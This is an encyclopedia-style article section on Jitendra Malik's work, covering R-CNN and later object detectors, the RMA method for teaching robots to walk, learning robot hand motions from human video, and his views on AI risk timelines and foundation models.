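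The score is mean average precision, or mAP. For each category, the benchmark sorts a program's boxes by confidence and computes precision and recall at each point down the list. As with boundaries, precision measures how much of the output is correct and recall how much of the truth is found, but here precision is the fraction of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the fraction of objects found. Average precision is roughly the average of the precision over all levels of recall. If there are two dogs and the program's first and third boxes are correct, precision is 1 when it finds the first dog and 2/3 when it finds the second, so the average precision is 0.83. The mAP is the mean of the average precisions for the 20 categories.

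Detecting objects with AlexNet required a way to apply it to parts of an image. One option was to slide a window across the image, but the units in the network's last convolutional layer respond to areas of 195 by 195 pixels, spaced 32 pixels apart, which is too coarse to place a box accurately. Another was to train a network to predict box coordinates directly. A group at Google had tried this and scored 30.5% on the 2007 version of the benchmark, on which R-CNN later scored 58.5%.

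The Berkeley team used regions instead. R-CNN stands for "regions with CNN features", and it works in four stages:

1. An existing program called selective search proposes about 2,000 regions that might contain an object. It merges small patches of similar colour and texture into larger ones, without knowing any categories.
2. R-CNN takes the box around each region, with a little of the surroundings, and stretches or squeezes it to 227 by 227 pixels. The CNN turns the result into a list of 4,096 numbers.
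3. A linear classifier for each category computes a weighted sum of those numbers as its score. If two boxes of the same category overlap heavily, the program keeps only the one with the higher score.
4. A further linear formula uses the CNN's output to shift and resize the box, since the original region often cuts off part of the object or includes too much background.

Training was difficult because PASCAL VOC had only thousands of labelled images, far too few for a network with tens of millions of adjustable weights. The team first trained the CNN to classify ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, a stage called pre-training. They then replaced its 1,000-category output with one for PASCAL VOC's 20 categories plus "background" and continued training on regions from that dataset. This second stage, called fine-tuning, used a tenth of the original step size to avoid erasing what the network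 had learned. Background regions vastly outnumber objects, so the team filled each batch with 32 regions with objects and 96 without.

The results on the 2010 version of the benchmark were:

| System | mAP |
|---|---|
| Deformable part model (HOG) | 33.4% |
| University of Amsterdam system, same type of regions as R-CNN | 35.1% |
| SegDPM, the previous best | 40.4% |
| R-CNN without box correction | 50.2% |
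| R-CNN | 53.7% |

The comparison with the Amsterdam system is the most informative because both programs used selective search. Most of the difference of almost 19 points must therefore come from how they described and classified the regions. The gain over SegDPM varied by type of object, with the score rising from 40.4% to 70.0% for dogs but only from 35.5% to 35.9% for bottles.

On the 2007 benchmark, Girshick and colleagues found that fine-tuning alone raised mAP from 46.2% to 54.2%, and adding box correction raised it to 58.5%. Even without fine-tuning, R-CNN was well ahead of the deformable part model's 33.7%, which means much of what the network had learned from ImageNet carried over to detection. Fine-tuning helped the last layers much more than the convolutional ones. This suggests that the early filters were already general and that the later layers needed to adapt to the new task.

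The experiments don't fully separate the benefit of the network from that of the data. R-CNN learned from over a million extra labelled images, while its rivals on PASCAL VOC used hand-designed features. Using a CNN doesn't by itself explain R-CNN's lead on ImageNet's 200-category detection benchmark for 2013, because most of the competing entries also used CNNs. R-CNN scored 31.4%, and the next best, a sliding-window system called OverFeat, scored 24.3%. A year later, several ImageNet entries used R-CNN or started from a network pre-trained on classification, including the winner, Google's GoogLeNet, which scored 43.9%.

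Girshick, the first author, led the work, and R-CNN's parts seem to have come from the four authors' earlier research. Girshick had been one of the main developers of the deformable part model, the system that R-CNN most clearly replaced. Donahue and Darrell had helped to show that AlexNet's internal descriptions were useful for other recognition tasks, and Darrell's group had produced Caffe, the software that ran the network. Malik's group had worked on segmentation for years and in 2009 had published a detector based on regions. R-CNN therefore directly applied Malik's argument that reorganization helps recognition, although selective search itself came from Amsterdam.

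It is less clear whether Malik was enthusiastic at first. Larry Zitnick, a vision researcher, made a joking lecture slide in which Girshick and Malik disagree about using CNNs for detection, one eager to try and the other doubtful. Zitnick's joke is weak evidence, but it fits Malik's description of himself as a sceptic.

By 2017, Malik was calling the AlexNet paper the most influential in machine learning and computer vision of the previous five years. He admitted that he, like most vision researchers, had not expected neural networks to compete with hand-designed methods, and he cited R-CNN as part of the conclusive evidence that they could. He gave much of the credit to large labelled datasets and to graphics processors (GPUs), which the video game industry had paid to develop. He also thought researchers had worried too much about large networks memorizing their training examples. Theoreticians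 could not yet explain why the training worked so reliably, but he was content to leave that question to them.

### Faster detectors

R-CNN's main weakness was speed. Processing an image took 13 seconds on a GPU and 53 on a CPU, because the CNN ran separately on about 2,000 regions that largely overlapped. Replacing AlexNet with a deeper network from Oxford raised mAP on the 2007 benchmark from 58.5% to 66.0%, but each run of that network took about seven times as long.

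Fast R-CNN (2015), which Girshick wrote alone after moving to Microsoft, removed most of the repeated computation. It runs the convolutional layers once over the whole image, then cuts out the part of their output that corresponds to each region. It also replaces the separate classifiers and box correction with a single network, so these parts are trained together. With the deeper network, the time per image fell from 47 seconds to about 0.3, not counting the time to find regions.

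Selective search, which took about 2 seconds per image, was now the slowest part. Faster R-CNN, by Shaoqing Ren, Kaiming He, Girshick and Jian Sun, replaced it with a small network that uses the same convolutional output as the detector. At each position, this network considers nine standard boxes of different sizes and proportions, called anchors, and estimates whether each contains an object and how to adjust it. Detection took about 0.2 seconds per image in total. In their talk slides, *A Brief History of Visual Object Detection*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) described hand-crafted regions as the last missing piece in a detector made entirely of neural networks. Malik did not co-author either successor to R-CNN.

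Later detectors dropped the separate region stage. YOLO and SSD, both from 2016, predict categories and boxes in one pass over the image. DETR, which researchers at FAIR introduced in 2020, uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It outputs a fixed number of boxes, many of them labelled "no object". During training, the Hungarian method pairs predicted boxes with real ones so that the total mismatch is as small as possible, as it does with points in shape contexts. Because each object is matched to only one box, the network learns not to produce duplicates.

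Most fast detectors of 2025 and 2026 descend from YOLO or DETR. Roboflow's RF-DETR (2025) starts from DINOv2, a network Meta pre-trained on unlabeled images. Its largest version scores above 60% in real time on COCO, a benchmark with 80 categories and a stricter measure of overlap than PASCAL VOC's. YOLO26, released in January 2026, no longer needs a separate step to remove duplicate boxes. Pre-training and fine-tuning remain standard, but the categories no longer have to be fixed in advance. SAM 3 finds objects that match a phrase, and general models such as Gemini and Qwen3-VL can locate a requested object by writing out the coordinates of a box. These models need far more computation per image, so a small specialized detector is still usually the better choice for a camera that must process every frame.

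## Robot learning and his views on language models

Malik's work on robots follows from his view that seeing gives an animal no advantage unless it helps the animal act, which he argued in the 21 July 2020 episode of Lex Fridman's podcast. The first multicellular animals that could move appeared roughly 500 million years ago. Moving let them reach food in different places, but only if they could tell where to go. Malik thinks vision researchers split object detection from 3D reconstruction for their own convenience. In an animal these processes run at the same time, because their original purpose was to guide movement.

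This history doesn't prove that a machine has to learn the same way. R-CNN learned to detect dogs from labelled photographs, without physical interaction. Malik himself raised a similar objection, that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, but said he would bet on learning like a child. His reasons were practical. A child playing with a ball both sees and feels it, so each sense can correct the other without anyone supplying labels. The child also chooses how to move, which makes each movement a small controlled experiment and helps separate causes from coincidences.

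### Walking without sight

A walking robot has to cope with conditions its designers can't measure in advance, such as slippery ground or a heavy load. Researchers often train its controller, called a policy, by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where the policy tries movements and gets a numerical reward for good ones. To prepare the policy for the real world, they can vary the simulated conditions so widely that it learns one way of walking that works in most of them, but that gait tends to be overcautious. They can also let the robot gather several minutes of data in each new place and then adjust the policy, but a robot that can't yet walk there may break while gathering the data.

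Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA) was an attempt to avoid both problems. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a policy in two phases for the A1, a fairly cheap four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kg and has three motors in each leg. Malik was the last author.

In the first phase, the policy receives information that a real robot wouldn't have. Seventeen numbers, together called e, describe the load and its position, the strength of each motor, the friction of the ground and the local height of the terrain. A small network μ compresses them into eight numbers, z, and the policy π chooses an action a:

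z = μ(e)

a = π(x, a′, z)

Here x is the robot's current state (its joint angles and speeds, its tilt, and which feet touch the ground) and a′ is its previous action. Each action is a set of target angles for the 12 joints. The two networks learn together, so z comes to represent the conditions that should change how the robot walks.

The reward favours moving forward at up to 0.35 metres per second and penalizes wasted effort, hard footfalls, slipping and jerky movement. With full penalties from the start, the simulated robot learned to stand still, so the team began with very small penalties and raised them gradually. This phase took 1.2 billion simulated steps, or about a day on a desktop computer with one graphics processor.

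In the second phase, another network, the adaptation module φ, learns to estimate z without access to e, using the last half-second of the robot's states and actions. This can work because a leg never moves exactly as commanded, and the discrepancy depends on the conditions. For example, a foot slides on oil, and a knee sags under a load. The simulator still provides the true z, so the team could train the module by minimizing the squared error ‖ẑ − z‖², where ẑ is the module's estimate.

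During this phase, the team ran the policy on the module's estimates of z, which were random at first, and trained the module on the resulting missteps. If the simulated robot had used the true z, it would have walked well, and the module would have had no examples of stumbling to learn from.

On the real robot, the policy sends commands 100 times a second and uses the latest estimate from the module, which updates about 10 times a second. Both networks were trained only in the simulator.

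| Real-world test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Sand, mud and tall vegetation | 100% |
| Memory foam mattress | 100% |
| Oily plastic sheet, with plastic over the feet | 90% |
| Piles of cement and pebbles | 80% |
| Stepping down 15 cm | 80% |
| Stairs on a hiking trail | 70% |

The robot had not been trained on stairs or on ground that sinks. It also carried loads of up to 12 kg, equal to its own weight, with a high success rate, while the manufacturer's controller started to do worse at 8 kg. In one run across the oil, parts of ẑ changed soon after the first slip. The robot recovered its rhythm with somewhat higher torque, and ẑ stayed at its new level while the floor remained slippery. This suggests that the module detects changes in conditions.

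The mattress and step-down figures come from only five trials each, so 80% means four successes. The simulated comparison is more reliable, with three separately trained policies and 1,000 runs for each. RMA succeeded in 73.5% of runs, close to the 76.2% for a policy that received the true z. The success rate was 62.4% for a policy trained only for robustness and 52.1% for RMA without its adaptation module.

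A version that estimated the 17 physical quantities themselves reached only 56.5%. Different combinations of conditions can affect the legs in the same way, so a program can't always distinguish them from movement alone, and the policy doesn't need that distinction. The test favoured methods that adapt quickly, though, because the simulated conditions changed every hundred steps on average.

The robot had no camera. It relied on proprioception, the sense of its own joint positions and movement, so it could detect a step only by treading on it or falling off it. Kumar and colleagues reported that the robot sometimes failed when it met a sudden drop on stairs or when rocks blocked several of its legs, and concluded that a reliable walking robot would need vision.

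In a Berkeley lecture on 20 March 2023, summarized in Berkeley Talks' *Jitendra Malik on the sensorimotor road to artificial intelligence* (2023), Malik described a way to add vision to the robot. When the robot stands on stairs, its joint angles give the depth of each foot. The team trained a vision network to predict, from the current camera image, what those depths would be 1.5 seconds later. By then the robot has taken the step, and its joint angles give the correct answer, so one sense provides the training signal for another, as with the child and the ball. The robot was clumsy on the first day, got further on the second and climbed all the way on the third.

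### Learning from human video

Training a robot to use its hands is harder than training it to walk. A simulator can generate endless rough ground, and the reward for walking is easy to define, but every household task needs its own objects and its own definition of success. In the abstract of his University of Washington lecture *Robot Learning, with inspiration from child development*, Malik (2024) wrote that robot learning lacked data on the scale available for language and vision. He thought that having robots imitate people in videos would do much to solve this problem.

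*Ego4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2021), the main data project of Malik's years at Meta, collected 3,670 hours of mostly unscripted video from head-mounted cameras worn by 931 people in nine countries. It also set five benchmark tasks, ranging from answering questions about what the wearer saw earlier to predicting what the wearer will do next.

*Do as I Do* (Paliwal, Etukuru and colleagues, June 2026), on which Malik was again the last author, turns ordinary videos into motions for a robot hand with 22 joints. A video of someone whisking eggs shows how the hand moves but not how hard it grips, and a robot's fingers differ from a person's in their lengths and joints. The title echoes his group's 2003 work on thirty-pixel figures, which also explored how to transfer one person's filmed actions to another figure.

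The first stage reconstructs the hand and the object in three dimensions. An existing program tracks the hand, and SAM 3D, a Meta network that Malik helped to develop, builds a solid model of the object from a single frame. Running SAM 3D separately on every frame would produce a slightly different whisk each time, in positions that jump about. The team therefore adjusted the way the network generates its output. At each step of generation, the program computes

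new value = (1 − α) × (network's own update) + α × (reference value)

For the object's shape, the reference is the model from the first chosen frame and α is at least 0.9, so the shape barely changes. For its position and orientation, the reference comes from the previous frame, and α depends on how fast the object seems to be turning. The program generates several candidates for each frame and picks one from the largest cluster of similar ones.

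The second stage finds robot movements that reproduce the motion in a physics simulator. The program tries many variations, favours those that keep the simulated object closest to its path in the video, and searches more narrowly around them. The team made three additions to an earlier method of this kind. They hold the object in place at the start while the robot hand finds a grip, push the object with small random forces so that unstable grips fail, and penalize movements in which the hand loses contact when it should be holding something.

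On 655 reconstructed motions, the earlier method succeeded 25% of the time and the new one 71%. The starting grip alone raised the success rate from 25% to 66%. The definition of success was fairly loose, allowing the object to be up to 10 cm out of position and about 29 degrees out of alignment on average. On a separate set of 1,352 clean motion-capture recordings, the success rate rose from 72% to 81%, so most of the benefit came from coping with noisy reconstructions.

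These results all come from simulation. The team also ran ten of the motions on a real two-armed robot, including whisking, pouring and hammering, but did not report a success rate. They aligned the starting positions by hand and replayed computed movements, which is much easier than adapting when an object has been moved.

The method handles only rigid objects and ignores the rest of the scene. Footage from a single camera often doesn't show whether a finger is touching an object or just passing in front of it. Suitable video is also scarce, even in a collection that other researchers had already filtered for hands touching objects. Paliwal and colleagues sampled 2,000 ten-second clips from it and could use 83.

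### Human-level AI and its risks

In the 2020 interview, Malik said that human-level AI was possible in principle but that he didn't expect it within 20 years. He called this a wild guess. He thought he could at least list the remaining problems in vision and robotics, but he suspected that language and high-level reasoning posed obstacles nobody had identified, and he expected language to be the hardest part of AI. He also considered vision more fundamental than language. Vision evolved hundreds of millions of years earlier, and he thought it supplied the notions of space, time and objects that every human language depends on.

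His expectation about language has held up badly. His favourite test of language understanding was to read a novel and answer arbitrary questions about it. Language models can now do this well, while robots remain much less dependable at ordinary housework. The shortage of robot data that Malik described in 2024 probably explains much of this gap. Evolution may also have been a poor guide to how hard each ability is to build. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in the 1980s that abilities with a long evolutionary history, such as seeing and moving, would be among the hardest to build because evolution had refined them so much.

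Malik gave another reason for caution, which he called the fallacy of the successful first step. In many vision problems, he said, a researcher can get half of the solution in a minute and 90% in a day, but 99% may take five years and 99.99% more than a lifetime. He applied this to self-driving cars and was pessimistic about full autonomy in the near future, because rare situations call for sophisticated reasoning. Waymo has since operated driverless taxis in several American cities, which is faster progress than his rule of thumb suggests, but the taxis run only within set areas.

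Malik called fears of human-level AI within 10 or 20 years unwarranted because he thought they assumed unrealistically fast progress. He acknowledged other risks of AI, pointing to biased decisions, medical diagnosis, the selection of job applicants and the pedestrian killed by an Uber test car in Arizona. He said that the people who deploy such systems share responsibility for the consequences. He saw safety as a continuous engineering duty rather than a problem that would arrive on a single future date and need a clever trick to solve.

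There are strong reasons to deal with present harms, but they don't show that the later risks are small. Malik's argument about the later risks depends almost entirely on slow progress, and in the same interview he acknowledged that deep learning had advanced faster than he expected. If progress is fast, his argument is much weaker, even if he is right that safety work should be continuous. He made these remarks more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, so they shouldn't be read as his current forecast.

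### "Castles in the air"

In August 2021, a large group at Stanford introduced the term "foundation model" for models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Malik objected to what the name implied in his *Response on "Foundation Models"*. He approved of training large general models and then fine-tuning them, as his group had done with R-CNN. But he questioned whether language models could serve as a template for all AI research, a stronger claim that he conceded the Stanford group might not have intended.

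He based his objection on the embodiment hypothesis, the view that intelligence arises from an agent's physical interaction with its environment. He quoted the cognitive scientists Linda Smith and Michael Gasser, who argue that starting as a baby in a physical, social and linguistic world is crucial to human intelligence. Malik thought "wide" AI would need perception, action, a common-sense grasp of physics and language tied to the physical world, though he didn't think it had to copy a baby's development in detail. He wrote that language models had shown their power only in "narrow" settings. He called them "castles in the air" because they lacked this grounding, but he also considered them quite useful.

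He also gave advice about research funding. In his experience, the field over-invests in its current methods and overlooks the next big idea. He thought it made sense for large companies to invest in language models, but wanted universities to pursue many different approaches.

Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang of the Stanford group replied in Stanford HAI's *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021). They quoted Malik's list of what AI needs and agreed that grounding was important, but pointed out that foundation models don't have to be language models. CLIP had learned from images paired with text, and MERLOT from YouTube videos with transcribed speech. PIGLeT connected a language model to a network that predicts physical events. Bommasani and Liang also said they did not believe that foundation models "alone are the foundation of AI".

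This reply answers the complaint about the name fairly well and narrows the disagreement to whether grounding requires action. CLIP associates the word "cup" with pictures of cups, but its training involves no physical handling of them. Malik's examples of childhood learning depend on the child choosing what to do and observing the result. His later work lies between the two positions. *Do as I Do* starts from videos that other people recorded and relies on two foundation models, SAM 3 and SAM 3D, before any trials with a simulated hand begin.

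The word "narrow" has become less accurate. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and later models are stronger.

Mathematics is unusually suited to such systems because a computer can often check the answers. Even so, language models are hard to call narrow when they can solve problems like these, write software and discuss novels, all of which they learned to do without a body. The results are strong evidence against the idea that advanced reasoning requires physical experience, but they don't test Malik's more modest claim that an AI without such experience will lack important abilities.

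### The sensorimotor road

Malik gave his 2023 Berkeley lecture less than four months after the release of ChatGPT. He began with animals, saying that nobody can discuss artificial intelligence without knowing something about natural intelligence. He took his slogan from the psychologist James Gibson: "We see in order to move and we move in order to see." His 2024 abstract follows the same approach and reports humanoid robots that walk over varied ground, a robot that finds named objects in an unfamiliar home, and robot hands that twist the caps off bottles. He considered touch and proprioception as important as vision for twisting off caps.

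Other researchers have started with networks trained on images and text from the web, then taught them to control robots. The results are called vision-language-action models. For *RT-2* (2023), Google DeepMind trained such a network to write out robot movements as if they were words. It succeeded in 62% of tests with objects, backgrounds or surroundings missing from its robot data, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which was not built on such a network. In *π0.5* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence reported a robot that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never entered. Removing the web data from its training made it worse at handling unfamiliar kinds of objects.

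These results are good evidence that knowledge from text and pictures carries over to physical tasks, and that a system can acquire this knowledge before it has a body. A child learns in the opposite order. But both systems also needed many recorded robot movements, and a network can't learn from text how much force will open a tight jar. Malik's 2021 objection was to building on language alone, and these systems also learn from pictures and recorded movements.
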